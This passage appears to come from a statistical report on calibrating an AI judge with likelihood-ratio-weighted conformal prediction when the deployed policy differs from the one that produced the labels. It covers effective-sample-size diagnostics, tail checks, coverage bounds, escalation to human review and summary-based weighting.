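| New items with an infinite threshold (α = 0.1) | 60% | 36% |

The sample ESS is highest when the responses that matter most are missing. The typical set lacks one kind of response, yet its sample ESS is about 200 times n/K², and it seems to meet the minimum of nine labels. The second set is more informative because it includes that kind of response, but its ESS is close to 1.

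*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) suggests that an estimate of K² well above n is a warning sign. But the usual estimate from the observed weights can never exceed n, because it equals n/ESS and ESS is at least 1. For the typical set, this estimate is about 100, while the true K² is 21,000.

A better test is to recompute the ESS on half of the labels. A settled ESS would halve, but in this case it typically falls only from about 10 with 1,000 labels to about 7 with 500.

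This test can also fail. Suppose the deployed policy writes 20% of its responses in a new style that the reference policy produces once in a million responses, and the two policies otherwise behave alike. A calibration set of 1,000 labels almost certainly contains none of that style, so every weight is 0.8. The sample ESS and the entropy-based ESS are then both 1,000 and the largest share is 0.1%, although the true K² is about 40,000.

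A published simulation by Elvira and colleagues shows the same pattern. They estimated the mean of a standard normal distribution from 4, 16 or 256 weighted draws from a normal distribution with a different mean. The sample ESS overstated the true ESS at every sample size, and the gap widened as the means moved apart, up to a distance of 3. The 1,000-token case corresponds to a distance of about 3.2. When they changed the width of the distribution instead of its mean, the sample ESS was sometimes too low, so a low value doesn't prove failure either.

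They raise two further objections that matter for a judge. The formula's derivation neglects the bias from dividing by the total weight, and this bias can be large in small samples. The formula also ignores the responses. A developer who resamples labels in proportion to their weights, to use unweighted software, gets an ESS of n even if most of the copies come from the same few labels.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) nevertheless use ESS to decide when to stop training. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, they learn logical rules that classify the trajectories of ships and robots, then calibrate the rules with weighted conformal prediction. They stop training when ESS/n changes by less than a set tolerance from one round to the next. This detects that the weights have stopped changing, which can happen even when ESS is 1% of n. They justify using ESS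 by proving that the variance of a weighted average is at most 1/ESS for quantities between −1 and 1. The proof treats the observed weights as fixed, so it doesn't cover the error from trajectories that the sample missed.

### The mean of the weights

The average of w under the reference policy is exactly 1, so the mean weight in the calibration set can be checked against 1. The ESS doesn't reflect this mean because it divides the weights by their total. In the example with the new style, the mean is 0.8, and the missing 0.2 is the new style's share of the deployed policy's output. More generally, the contribution of responses with weights up to b to the average under the reference policy equals their probability under the deployed policy. If a calibration set has no weights above b, its mean tends to be near that probability. A mean of 0.6 suggests that the labels fail to represent a large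 part of what the deployed policy writes.

When the number of weights n is far below exp(KL), their average is likely to fall well below its expected value of 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis bound the chance that it doesn't, and Beh and colleagues restate their bound. For example, if responses have 10,000 tokens and drift by 0.005 nats per token, the KL divergence is 50 nats, and the chance that 1,000 weights average one half or more is at most 3%.

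The check is weaker closer to the transition. In the typical 1,000-token set, the mean is 0.61 with an apparent standard error of 0.20, which is only borderline evidence of a problem. The true standard error is 4.6, but the set does not contain the large weights that produce it. A single large weight can also bring the mean back to 1 or push it well above 1. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) plots the running mean for weights with infinite variance, and the mean still makes large jumps after 100,000 draws.

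The ratio of the deployed policy's probability to the reference policy's probability for the first t tokens also averages 1 at every t, so a developer can plot this average against t. If it departs from 1 within the first few tokens, there is probably a programming error, such as computing the reference policy's probabilities at the wrong temperature. If it starts near 1 and falls later, the calibration set has too few representative responses from about that length onward. The plot can't reveal a wrong temperature for the deployed policy, because any proper distribution in the numerator gives an average of 1.

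### The Pareto tail index

Vehtari and colleagues use the shape of the weights' upper tail to judge whether weights larger than those observed are likely. They take the largest n/5 or 3√n weights, whichever is fewer, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. With 1,000 labels, the fit uses 95 weights. The shape parameter k measures how slowly the tail thins out. A value below 1/2 implies that the weights have finite variance, and a value of 1 or more implies that even their mean is infinite.

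In simulations, all the methods tested worked well when the estimate of k was below 1/3. Between 0.5 and about 0.7, estimates remained useful if the largest weights were replaced with smoothed values from the fitted distribution. Above 0.7, convergence was too slow to be practical. The 2024 version of the method has a stricter cut-off for small samples. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives it as the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(n), where n is the number of labels. The cut-off is 0.5 for 100 labels, 0.63 for 500 and 0.67 for 1,000, and it reaches 0.7 at about 2,200. These cut-offs are for smoothed weights. Weighted conformal calibration uses raw weights, and the error with those already grows considerably as k approaches 1/2, so a developer should be concerned once k is near 1/2.

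The index detects the collapse in the 1,000-token case, where the spacing of the top weights in the typical set corresponds to a k between 1.0 and 1.3, far above the cut-off. This k can't be taken literally, because K² is finite for a language model with a length cap. It describes the part of the tail that the sample has reached.

The index is less reliable in small samples. The method pulls the estimate towards 0.5 as strongly as ten extra observations would. With 100 labels it fits only 20 weights, so the estimate moves a third of the way to 0.5. The index also fails on the new-style example, where the observed weights are all equal and have no tail to fit.

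### Why the score matters

None of these diagnostics uses the judge's scores, so none can tell whether the large weights fall on hits or on misses. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, isolates the part of the variance that depends on this. With many labels, the variance of the calibration-conditional coverage is close to

[α²K² + (1 − 2α)M]/n,

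where M is the average of w over the deployed policy's responses, counting w as zero unless the score is above the threshold. These are the misses, where the set excludes the human's verdict.

Pournaderi's main example has a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1% of the deployment population. Each member of the subgroup has a weight of 21, and every other item has a weight of 0.99. K² is 1.2, so 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of n/K² = 833. With α = 0.05, the variance formula gives an effective sample size of about 1,000 if the judge's misses all fall outside the subgroup, but only about 200 if they include the whole subgroup. Two judges with the same weights have the same n/K², but one can need five times as many labels as the other for the same precision.

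A developer can account for the score in two ways. With human labels, they can compute the ESS of the misses alone. A variant of the ESS proposed by Elvira and colleagues reduces to this when the quantity of interest is whether an item is a miss. Misses usually account for most of the variance, so their ESS is more relevant than that of the whole sample. Without labels, the developer can use Pournaderi's worst case, which is n divided by the average weight among the α share of deployed responses with the largest weights. In the example this average is 5.2, so 1,000 labels are worth at least about 190.

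### What fresh responses reveal without human labels

Computing w requires only the two models, so a developer can sample thousands of new responses from the deployed policy and compute w for each. Responses with large weights are more common in these samples than in the calibration data. In Pournaderi's example, 5,000 draws from the deployment population contain about 50 members of the subgroup on average, compared with 2.5 in the same number of draws from the calibration population.

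The average of log w over the fresh responses estimates the KL divergence. In the 1,000-token case, 1,000 responses give 5.0 nats with a standard error of 0.1. Computing the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position and summing along the response makes the estimate less noisy. If the estimate exceeds log n, the calibration set is too small. K² is much harder to estimate. The average of w over fresh responses equals K² in theory, but even with 10,000 responses its standard error in this case is larger than K².

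A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the set is adequate. In the new-style example, the divergence is 2.3 nats, well below log 1,000 (6.9). The share of fresh responses with w above n is a useful additional check because it estimates how much of the deployed policy's output a set of n labels is likely to miss altogether. This share is a simple proportion with an ordinary margin of error. It is 20% for the new style and 27% for the 1,000-token case.

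The same fresh responses also show what share of new items would have an infinite threshold. At α = 0.1, this happens when the new response's weight is more than a ninth of the calibration total. For the typical 1,000-token set, 60% of new items have an infinite threshold and go to a human, even though the sample ESS of 10 seemed sufficient. This share directly measures the cost of human review, so the acceptable level depends on the review budget.

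However, a low share doesn't show that the finite thresholds are reliable. One very large calibration weight makes the total large and the thresholds finite. In the table's last column, the share falls to 36% while a single label holds 89% of the weight. The warning also disappears if the software leaves out the new item's own weight, as Wang and colleagues' threshold formula does, because every item then gets the same finite threshold.

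Developers should report these figures separately for each type of prompt and each range of response lengths. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts lead to 100-token responses and half to 1,000-token responses, with the drift used throughout. The pooled sample ESS is typically about 50, but the short responses have an ESS of about 185 and the long ones about 7. The long responses also receive only about 35% of the total weight when they should receive half, because their largest weights are missing from the sample.

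The mean of w should be 1 within each type of prompt, but not within a range of lengths if the policies differ in how long their answers are. There it should equal the ratio of the two policies' frequencies for that range. This is an instance of a more general balance check. Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun (2026), in *CONFHIT*, use one for models that generate candidate drug molecules. They choose a feature f that can be measured on every molecule, and compare its weighted average over the n calibration items with its plain average over k generated ones:

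|(1/n) Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) − (1/k) Σ f(xⱼ)|.

If f is 1 for every item, this is the check on the mean of w. For an AI judge, good features include response length, whether the response is a refusal, and the judge's confidence, which is closely related to the threshold. In the 1,000-token case, the deployed policy chooses the first word 55% of the time and the reference policy 50%. Reweighting the typical set, with the weights divided by their total, gives 54%. The difference between 54% and 55% is small but well outside the margin of error, about 0.1 points for 1,000 fresh responses.

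Laghuvarapu and colleagues had to estimate their ratio, and they report that using the estimate improved the balance of key features. An imbalance in their setting could come from a poor estimate or from too few samples. With exact language-model ratios, the likely causes are too few labels or a mistake in the probabilities, such as using the wrong temperature for the deployed policy, which can't be detected from the mean of w. Balance on the chosen features doesn't show that other features are balanced.

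### A checklist

The order below puts errors in the ratio first, then the checks on fresh responses, and leaves those that need human labels until last.

1. Plot the average ratio for the first t tokens on responses from the reference policy. Fix any departure from 1 in the first few tokens before going on.
2. Sample at least 1,000 fresh responses from the deployed policy on deployment prompts. If the KL divergence exceeds log n, treat the calibration set as collapsed.
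3. Find the share of fresh responses with w above n. If it is comparable to α or larger, the labels may miss enough of the deployed policy's output to use up the whole error allowance.
4. Compute the share of fresh responses with an infinite threshold, and compare it with the budget for human review.
5. Compare weighted and fresh averages of length, refusals and the judge's confidence.
6. Compute the sample ESS and the largest weight's share for each prompt type and length range. Be concerned if the ESS is below about 100, if it fails to roughly double from half the labels to all of them, or if one label's share exceeds α.
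7. Fit the Pareto tail index. For raw weights, treat a value above 0.5 as a warning and a value above the sample-size cut-off as a failure.
8. Once the human verdicts are in, compute the ESS of the misses alone. If one or two labels dominate it, the threshold is unreliable even when the overall ESS is high.

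## Keeping the full ratio: which guarantee survives and what it costs

A developer who finds that the effective sample size has shrunk can still weight every label by the full sequence ratio. The best argument for doing so is that the developer doesn't need to know which kinds of answers the judge gets wrong. If the deployed policy writes more of the answers that the judge overrates, those answers automatically get more weight, whereas a correction based on length or topic works only if someone has identified which features matter. The ratio also doesn't depend on the judge, so a developer can replace the judge, or change how it expresses confidence, and keep the same weights.

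### Marginal coverage at any effective sample size

The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues requires no minimum effective sample size (ESS). If the draws are independent and the ratios are exact, prediction sets built from 1,000 labels with an ESS of 1 still contain the human's verdict at least 90% of the time, averaged over calibration sets and new responses.

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* also distinguishes validity from usefulness, noting that concentrated weights can make the threshold infinite without changing the coverage guarantee. In its robot experiment, the ESS of 500 calibration examples fell to 73 as the shift grew, while coverage at a nominal 90% stayed between 90% and 92%. The prediction regions grew by only 8%. No threshold became infinite because the largest ratio was 20. The 500 weights added up to about 500, and at α = 0.1 a new item gets an infinite threshold only if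 its weight exceeds a ninth of that total, or about 55.

Long responses have no such ceiling. In the typical 1,000-token calibration set, where 60% of new responses get an infinite threshold, the weights add up to only 610. The median new response has a weight of 148, which is more than a ninth of that total (68). Averaged over calibration sets, about 58% of 1,000-token responses go to a human. At the same drift, the share is about 17% for 500-token responses and 0.4% for 200-token ones. Reducing it to 10% at 1,000 tokens would take roughly 85,000 labels.

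The escalated responses are the ones most typical of the new model, so the responses the judge still decides alone are mostly ones the old model might also have written.

The escalated 58% also weaken the guarantee for the other 42%, the responses with a finite threshold. The guarantee permits misses on 10% of all responses, and because escalated responses never count as misses, all the misses can fall on the 42%. Nearly a quarter of those responses could therefore have a set that omits the human's verdict.

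### The coverage of a single calibration set

Calibration-conditional coverage is harder to keep. With a target of 90%, the true coverage of the weighted threshold varies around 90% across calibration sets and falls short for about half of them. More labels reduce the variation, but about half the sets still fall short. A developer who wants coverage of at least 1 − α from most calibration sets has to set the threshold at level 1 − α + γ, with the margin γ large enough that coverage falls below 1 − α for at most a share δ of calibration sets. If γ reaches α, the level is 100% and every item goes to a human.

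In a September 2026 preprint, Pournaderi bounds the margin with a short argument that leaves out the new item's own weight, so all new responses share one threshold τ. Putting that weight back can only raise the threshold, so a limit on undercoverage still applies.

Suppose τ, set at level 1 − α, misses more than α + γ of the deployed policy's responses. Let q be the score at which the true miss rate would be exactly α + γ, and let Zᵢ be 1 if calibration score Sᵢ is below q and 0 otherwise.

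1. Since τ misses too much, it lies below q.
2. The weighted share of calibration scores up to τ is at least 1 − α, so the weighted share below q is also at least 1 − α.
3. Multiplying through by the total weight gives a statement about a plain average: the mean of wᵢ(Zᵢ − (1 − α)) is at least zero.
4. Under the reference policy each of these terms has expected value −γ, because weighting by w turns an average under π0 into an average under π.

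Coverage can therefore fall short by γ only if an average of n independent terms exceeds its expected value by γ. A single concentration inequality limits the chance of this, which completes the proof. An earlier bound by the same author and a co-author controlled the error at every threshold at once, but it contained an unknown constant, so it could not certify an actual threshold.

The bounds assume independent labels, exact ratios, and a known number B that the ratio never exceeds. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the terms and gives a margin of

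B · √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance, and its main term is

√(2Bα(1 − α) · log(1/δ) / n).

With B = 4 and α = δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding margin drops below α at 9,600 labels and the Bernstein margin at 1,100. The procedure escalates every item until the margin it uses drops below α. A Bernstein margin of two percentage points requires about 4,400 labels.

A shift with a largest likelihood ratio of 4 is small. Best-of-4 selection has a largest ratio of exactly 4. When a model shifts each token from 50/50 to 55/45, the largest possible ratio passes 4 at the fifteenth token.

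### Replacing the largest ratio with a tail average

The largest ratio can be a poor measure of difficulty, because very few responses may come near it. The misses account for most of the variance, and in the worst case they are the α share of deployed responses with the largest weights. Pournaderi therefore replaces B in the main term with A, the average ratio over that share. For α up to 1/2, the variance that sets the margin is at most

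σ² = α²K² + (1 − 2α)αA,

where the old bound had α(1 − α)B.

In the rare-subgroup example, where the largest ratio is 21 and A is 5.2 at α = 0.05, the variance falls from 1.0 to 0.24.

The change also helps when drift is spread over many tokens, but usually not enough. In the 1,000-token case, B is 1.1 to the power 1,000, a 42-digit number, and A is about 200,000 at α = 0.1.

The bound still depends on B through a lower-order term, which shrinks as 1/n but can be the larger term for products of token ratios. With 100-token responses, A is only about 10, but B is nearly 14,000. At α = δ = 0.1, it takes about 22,000 labels to bring the margin below α, almost all of them because of B. Pournaderi gives a cruder bound, based on Chebyshev's inequality, that needs only the second moment of the ratio. Its margin is K/√(nδ), so at 100 tokens it requires at least 2,700 labels. Capping the ratio at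 a chosen maximum is the other way to avoid the problem, but it adds bias because responses above the cap then count for less than they should.

These formulas also assume that the developer knows K², A and B. For best-of-N selection, they follow from w = N·u^(N−1). For other models, the developer can estimate K² and A from unlabelled responses of the reference policy, which takes only computing time, but must still know B. The estimates need enough responses to include the rare large ratios. In the subgroup example with 5,000 labels, Pournaderi found that the certified intervals were about 10% wider than at zero margin with exact values of K² and A, 29% wider with estimates from 10,000 unlabelled examples, and 13% wider with estimates from a million. The number of unlabelled examples needed grows with B², which rules out the method when B is 14,000.

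### A lower limit on the error

Could a better rule than the weighted quantile avoid the loss? Pournaderi proves a limit for any rule that applies one threshold to all new responses, including rules that use randomness or know the exact ratio. For every such rule there is some relationship between responses and scores for which, with probability at least 1/4, the true coverage differs from 1 − α by at least

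(1 / 4√2) · √(K²α(1 − α) / n).

So the shift makes the K² loss unavoidable. Any rule that guarantees coverage for at least three quarters of calibration sets must, for some such relationship, overcover by this amount in a substantial share of those sets.

The constant in the limit is small. For best-of-4 with 1,000 labels, where K² is 16/7, the limit is 0.25 percentage points, while the actual standard deviation is between 1 and 1.6 points. The limit establishes how the error scales with K² and n, but it is too far below the actual error to be much help in choosing a label budget.

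The theorem requires α ≤ 1/2 and n ≥ B²/(4αK²). At α = 0.1, best-of-4 meets the second condition with 18 labels, whereas 100-token responses with the usual drift would need about 180 million. The proof also assumes that the score for each response can take a continuous range of values. A judge that chooses between two verdicts doesn't satisfy this, because its score for a given response has only two possible values. For the standard AI judge in this setting, the limit therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that no more efficient rule exists.

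Even where the theorem applies, a gap remains between the lower limit, which contains K², and the upper bound, which contains A. The weighted quantile actually has the larger variance when its misses fall on the most heavily weighted responses. Pournaderi leaves open whether some other rule could avoid this larger variance.

### What happens with many labels

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, a November 2026 preprint by the same author, shows that the coverage error is approximately normal in large samples if K² is finite and the scores have a continuous distribution under the deployed policy. Finite K² is also the condition for the usual 1/√n rate. The effect of the new item's own weight shrinks faster than that rate, so results for the shared threshold also hold for the original method. Without that weight, however, the marginal guarantee fails even when all weights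 are equal. With ten labels and a 90% target, for example, the threshold is the ninth score and coverage is 9/11, or 82%.

The paper also shows how much K² leaves out. In one example, the weight is 4x³ for a uniform x, the same as in best-of-4 selection. The author paired these weights with scores in three ways, all with K² = 16/7, and measured the variance at 90% coverage over 20,000 simulated calibration sets. The last column converts the variance into a number of equally weighted labels.

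| Where the large weights fall | n × variance of coverage | Value of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| On large nonconformity scores | 0.246 | 366 |
| Unrelated to the score | 0.206 | 437 |
| On small nonconformity scores | 0.114 | 789 |

Under best-of-4, a judge that makes most of its mistakes on responses the reward model scores highly needs about twice as many labels as a judge that makes most of them on other responses.

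In the middle row, the weighted threshold is also statistically efficient, meaning that no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. The paper proves that the threshold is efficient if and only if the ratio is uncorrelated with whether a hit occurs under the deployed policy. The result assumes that the ratio is known, K² is finite and above 1, and the scores are continuous.

When the two are correlated, a correction recovers the lost precision. The developer knows that w averages exactly 1 under the reference policy, so if the calibration weights average 0.9, the shortfall helps estimate the error in the weighted share. Dividing by the total weight already adjusts for this, but generally by the wrong amount. The efficient threshold estimates the right amount from the data. In an example whose weights have the same distribution as in the 100-token case, apart from the normal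 approximation, it cuts the variance at 90% coverage from 0.545/n to 0.463/n, a 15% reduction. In the best-of-4 example with weight on large scores, the reduction is below 1%. However, the corrected threshold is not a weighted quantile, and it loses the finite-sample marginal guarantee. For an AI judge, the lower variance doesn't seem worth that loss, since marginal coverage is the one property that holds at every sample size.

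If K² is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly. The paper assumes that the chance of a ratio above t falls roughly as t to the power −p, with p between 1 and 2, and that among the very largest ratios the score is unrelated to the size of the ratio. The error then shrinks at a rate close to n^−(1−1/p), and its distribution is a stable law with much heavier tails than the normal distribution. At p = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many when K² is finite. The tails are heavy because a single label with an enormous weight can pull the threshold towards its own score, as in the ten-label example.

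K² is normally finite for a language model with a length cap, so the stable law could at most describe the errors at sample sizes too small for the normal limit to apply. It doesn't describe even those errors in the 1,000-token case, where the tail index k was between 1.0 and 1.3. Since k corresponds to 1/p, p is at or below 1, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Both papers are preprints, and the November one reports that AI models helped develop its proofs and review the manuscript. The theorems deserve somewhat more caution than the 2019 result on marginal coverage.

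### Three procedures that use every ratio

Pournaderi describes and tests two alternatives to the inflated weighted quantile (the weighted threshold computed at the raised level). Like the inflated quantile, both use the exact ratio and guarantee calibration-conditional coverage.

Park and colleagues use rejection sampling, keeping each label with probability w/B, where w is the label's likelihood ratio and B is the largest possible ratio. On average, n/B labels remain. These are an ordinary sample from the deployed policy, so an exact binomial limit applies to them. Using the largest observed ratio as B would not give a valid sample.

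Almeida and colleagues keep all the labels and test thresholds one at a time. If each miss counts as w and each hit as zero, the average equals the miss rate on the deployed policy. Starting from the most cautious threshold, they test whether this average exceeds α. They relax the threshold as long as the test rules that out, and stop the first time it doesn't. Because one term in the average can be as large as B, the tests that Pournaderi ran include a penalty proportional to B/n. Almeida and colleagues prefer a betting-based test, which Pournaderi's comparison leaves out.

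The table shows how much wider each procedure's typical prediction interval was than the interval with no safety margin, for the subgroup example at α = δ = 0.05. For the weighted quantile, Pournaderi used Bentkus's inequality, which gave a slightly smaller margin than Bernstein's.

| Labels | Inflated weighted quantile | Rejection sampling | Weighted threshold testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 19% | 37% | 57% |
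| 5,000 | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 8% | 11% |

These are intervals for a numerical outcome. For an AI judge, a larger margin means that more sets contain both verdicts, so more cases are escalated. How much escalation rises with the margin depends on how the judge's scores are distributed.

When large ratios are common, the order changes and rejection sampling does best. In a smooth shift with a largest ratio of 4.07 and a tail average of 3.97, rejection sampling with 2,000 labels made intervals 10% wider, while the other two methods each made them 13% wider. Pournaderi's approximate rule is that, for small α and δ = 0.05, the weighted quantile has the advantage when A is below 0.45B. In best-of-N selection, A is above that threshold. For example, with N = 16 and α = 0.1, A is 15.2 and B is 16. Rejection sampling is therefore probably the better choice for calibrating a judge for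 best-of-N output.

Its drawback is that the result depends on chance as well as on the data. Pournaderi took one calibration set of 5,000 labels from the subgroup example and repeated the rejection step 300 times. About 240 labels remained each time, and the true coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8%. Two teams with identical labels could therefore get noticeably different thresholds. A team could also rerun the procedure until it got a threshold it liked, which would void the guarantee, so teams should fix the random seed in advance.

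### When the guarantee covers only accepted verdicts

All the results so far concern coverage over every response, but the algebra carries over to the error rate among accepted verdicts. Let C be 1 if the judge's confidence clears λ, and let D be 1 if the human disagrees with its verdict. The error rate among accepted verdicts is at most α exactly when the average of

w · C · (D − α)

under the reference policy is zero or less. This is the average of a quantity with a range of B, so a weighted test can check it for each λ in turn. Only labels that clear λ contribute, so the relevant ESS is that of the accepted items, which may be much smaller than the ESS of the full set.

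Rejection sampling is simpler still. It turns the weighted labels back into plain counts, so the binomial threshold search from *Trust or Escalate* works unchanged on the surviving labels. At α = δ = 0.1, that search needs 22 labels above the threshold with no disagreements. If 60% of responses clear the threshold, this requires about 22B/0.6 labels before rejection, which is about 590 for best-of-16 and over half a million for a fine-tuned model with a B of 14,000.

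Neither method has the protection that the mass at infinity provides. A confidence threshold accepts a response with a huge weight if the judge's confidence is high enough, even though no labeled response resembles it. Escalating every response whose ratio exceeds a chosen cap fixes this. It needs no extra information, because the developer can compute the ratio before accepting a verdict. The cap also replaces B in the calculation. Escalation introduces no bias, because the remaining responses keep their exact ratios and the escalated ones never receive an automatic verdict. Clipping, by contrast, lowers the large weights but leaves those responses in the pool.

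The next table shows the loss with a cap of 20 and the usual drift, assuming that 60% of the responses below the cap clear the confidence threshold. The last column gives the number of labels needed for rejection sampling to leave, on average, the 22 that the search needs.

| Tokens in the response | Escalated because w exceeds 20 | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 740 |
| 200 | 8% | 800 |
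| 500 | 41% | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 2,800 |

A single disagreement among the surviving labels raises the requirement from 22 to 38, so a realistic budget is about twice as large. The label counts are still moderate at every length, but people must read a larger share of the responses as length increases. At 1,000 tokens, the judge would decide only about 16% of responses.

### Workable divergences and label budgets

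The last table collects the coverage guarantees at α = δ = 0.1. The final column, where no cap applies, gives the fewest labels at which the better of Pournaderi's Bernstein-type and Chebyshev bounds leaves a margin smaller than α.

| Shift | K² | Largest ratio | Fewest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 2.3 | 4 | 200 |
| Best-of-16 | 8.3 | 16 | 770 |
| 50 tokens | 1.6 | 117 | 400 |
| 100 tokens | 2.7 | 14,000 | 2,700 |
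| 200 tokens | 7.3 | 190 million | 7,300 |
| 500 tokens | 145 | 21 digits | 145,000 |
| 1,000 tokens | 21,000 | 42 digits | 21 million |

Best-of-16 and 200-token drift have a similar K², but the drift case needs almost ten times as many labels because the developer can prove less about its rare, huge ratios. A known upper limit on w greatly reduces the number of labels needed.

A developer who accepts an approximate guarantee needs fewer labels. The normal approximation gives a margin of 1.28 standard deviations at δ = 0.1. For the 100-token weights in the November paper, with 1,000 labels, this margin is 3 percentage points, so the developer would set the threshold at 93%.

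The approximation is somewhat optimistic. In simulations with those weights and 2,000 labels, bootstrap margins designed to fail in 10% of calibration sets mostly failed in 11% to 14%. Although the ratio was estimated in these simulations, the paper attributes the excess failures to the weights. When the largest weights happen to fall on low scores, coverage is poor and a larger margin is needed, but the estimated variance is small, which makes the margin smaller.

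With 1,000 labels, keeping the full ratio is sensible up to a K² of about 10. That is a Rényi divergence of 2.3 nats, or a KL divergence of a little over 1 nat when the drift is even. A response reaches this limit at about 230 tokens if the Rényi divergence is 0.01 nats per token, or at 2,300 tokens if it is 0.001. At the limit, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 points if the weights are unrelated to the judge's errors. With 10,000 labels, the limit on K² rises to 100, but the maximum response length only doubles.

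When K² is 10, though, 100 new labels on the deployed policy's responses would give the same precision as those 1,000 old ones. The full ratio is therefore most attractive when the old labels already exist or the deployed policy changes too often for people to label each version.

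## Weighting prompts, groups or summaries instead of whole responses

The full sequence ratio corrects for every difference between two policies, including many that don't affect the judge. For example, w changes wherever the deployed policy writes "however" and the reference policy wrote "but", although the judge and the human reviewer probably treat the two words alike. Clipping reduces the largest weights but leaves this irrelevant variation in the others. A developer can remove it by weighting each label according to a short summary of the prompt and response, such as the topic, the length or the judge's own assessment. The weights become much more even, and the limit on their spread doesn't depend on the number of tokens. But the developer has to assume that nothing the summary leaves out affects the judge's error rate.

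### Averaging the ratio within a summary

Let Z be any summary that a program can compute from a prompt and a response. Write P(z) for the share of the reference policy's responses that have summary z, and Q(z) for the deployed policy's share. The summary weight is

w_Z(z) = Q(z) / P(z).

The ratio for a summary z, Q(z)/P(z), equals the average of w over the reference policy's responses with that summary. The deployed policy's probability for each response is w times the reference policy's, so the deployed policy's total over those responses, Q(z), is P(z) times the average of w within the group. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, uses the same identity for air-quality sensors, where the ratio for the observed readings is the average of a ratio that also depends on the unobserved pollution level.

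Within each value of Z, the average of w² is the square of the average plus the variance:

mean of (w² | z) = w_Z(z)² + Var(w | z).

Averaging over z under the reference policy, and writing K_Z² for the mean of w_Z², gives

K² = K_Z² + mean of Var(w | Z).

A variance is never negative, so K_Z² can't exceed K². This is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which discarding information can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. K_Z² equals K² only if w is constant within each value of Z.

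K_Z² is also limited if the summary takes only a few values and each is common. No weight w_Z(z) can exceed 1/P(z), and K_Z² can't exceed the largest weight because it is the average of w_Z over the deployed policy's responses. If the rarest of four groups makes up 10% of the reference policy's responses, K_Z² is at most 10, and 1,000 labels have an ESS of at least about 100. These bounds don't depend on response length.

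In the 1,000-token case, the deployed policy raises the probability of one of two words from 50% to 55% at every position. Suppose Z records only whether that word fills more than half the positions, which happens in 49% of the reference policy's responses and 99.9% of the deployed policy's. K_Z² is then 2.05, compared with 21,000 for the full ratio, and 1,000 labels give an effective sample size of about 490. If Z recorded the exact count of the word instead, K_Z² would still be 21,000, because w depends only on that count.

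Developers should estimate w_Z by counting how often each summary value occurs in responses from the two policies. Averaging w over the responses that share a summary value gives the same answer in theory, but the heavy tail of w makes that average unreliable. In a typical 1,000-token calibration set, the average of w among responses where the favoured word has a majority is about 1.25, while the true value is 2.05. Counting in 1,000 responses from each policy gives 2.05 with a standard error of about 3%, and needs no human labels.

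### The assumption that replaces the exact ratio

Weighted conformal calibration can use pairs (Z, S), where S is the nonconformity score of the human's verdict. The likelihood ratio for a pair reduces to w_Z only if S has the same distribution given Z under both policies. Among responses with the same summary, the judge's scores must therefore relate to the human verdicts in the same way whichever policy wrote the response. The full ratio needs only the human verdict on a given response not to depend on which policy wrote it.

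When the assumption fails, the error in the estimated coverage of a fixed threshold is the covariance between w and a hit among the reference policy's responses with the same value of Z, averaged over the values of Z. The error is zero if the responses that the deployed policy favours are neither easier nor harder for the judge than others with the same summary.

The bias can also be very large. Suppose that in the 1,000-token case the judge is wrong exactly when the favoured word appears at least 529 times. The reference policy writes such responses 3.6% of the time and the deployed policy 91% of the time. The majority summary roughly doubles their weight, so the estimated error rate is 7%. Weighting the typical calibration set by the full ratio would give an estimate of about 86%, despite a sample ESS of only 10. The summary's ESS of 490 does not reflect its error, because ESS measures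 variance and the error is bias.

A developer can use the existing labels to partly check the summary. Because w can be computed exactly, the developer can test whether the judge's misses become more common within each group as log w rises. If they do, the summary has left out something related to those misses. But the check covers only the range of w in the calibration set, and in the 1,000-token case about half of the deployed policy's responses lie beyond that range.

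Even if a judge treats two policies' responses alike, the same verdict can imply a different chance that a response is acceptable. Choi notes that a sensor may always respond in the same way to a given pollution level, yet the same reading can imply a different level when pollution becomes more or less common. Suppose a judge approves 90% of acceptable responses and 20% of unacceptable ones, whichever policy wrote them. If 80% of the reference policy's responses are acceptable, an approved response is acceptable 95% of the time. If only 50% of the deployed policy's responses are acceptable, that figure drops to 82%. If the judge's verdict were the summary used for weighting, the calibration would still assume that 95% of the deployed policy's approved responses are acceptable.

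*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the judge's overall approval rate using its sensitivity (the rate at which it approves acceptable responses) and specificity (the rate at which it rejects unacceptable ones). The correction stays unbiased when the share of acceptable responses changes, provided those two rates don't. It fails if the new policy writes unacceptable answers that fool the judge more often. When the share of acceptable responses changes, sensitivity and specificity generally can't stay fixed if the probability that a response is acceptable given the judge's output also does, so a developer has to decide which is more likely to hold.

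### Two meanings of per-prompt weighting

"Weighting by prompt" can mean weighting each label by how much more common its prompt has become. This is summary weighting with Z equal to the prompt. If coding questions are twice as common in a new product, each label on a coding question counts double. These weights correct for a change in the prompts but not in the policy that responds to them. For any single prompt, w averages 1 over the reference policy's responses, so if the mix of prompts stays the same, every prompt weight is 1. K_Z² is then 1 and the ESS is n, the best possible values, but the calibration is the same as without weights.

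The phrase can also mean sampling several responses to each prompt from the reference policy, labelling them all, and dividing each response's w by the total for its prompt. Every prompt then counts equally. This makes sense because w averages 1 for every prompt, so differences between the prompts' totals come from sampling noise. But within a prompt, the response with the largest w can still have nearly all the weight.

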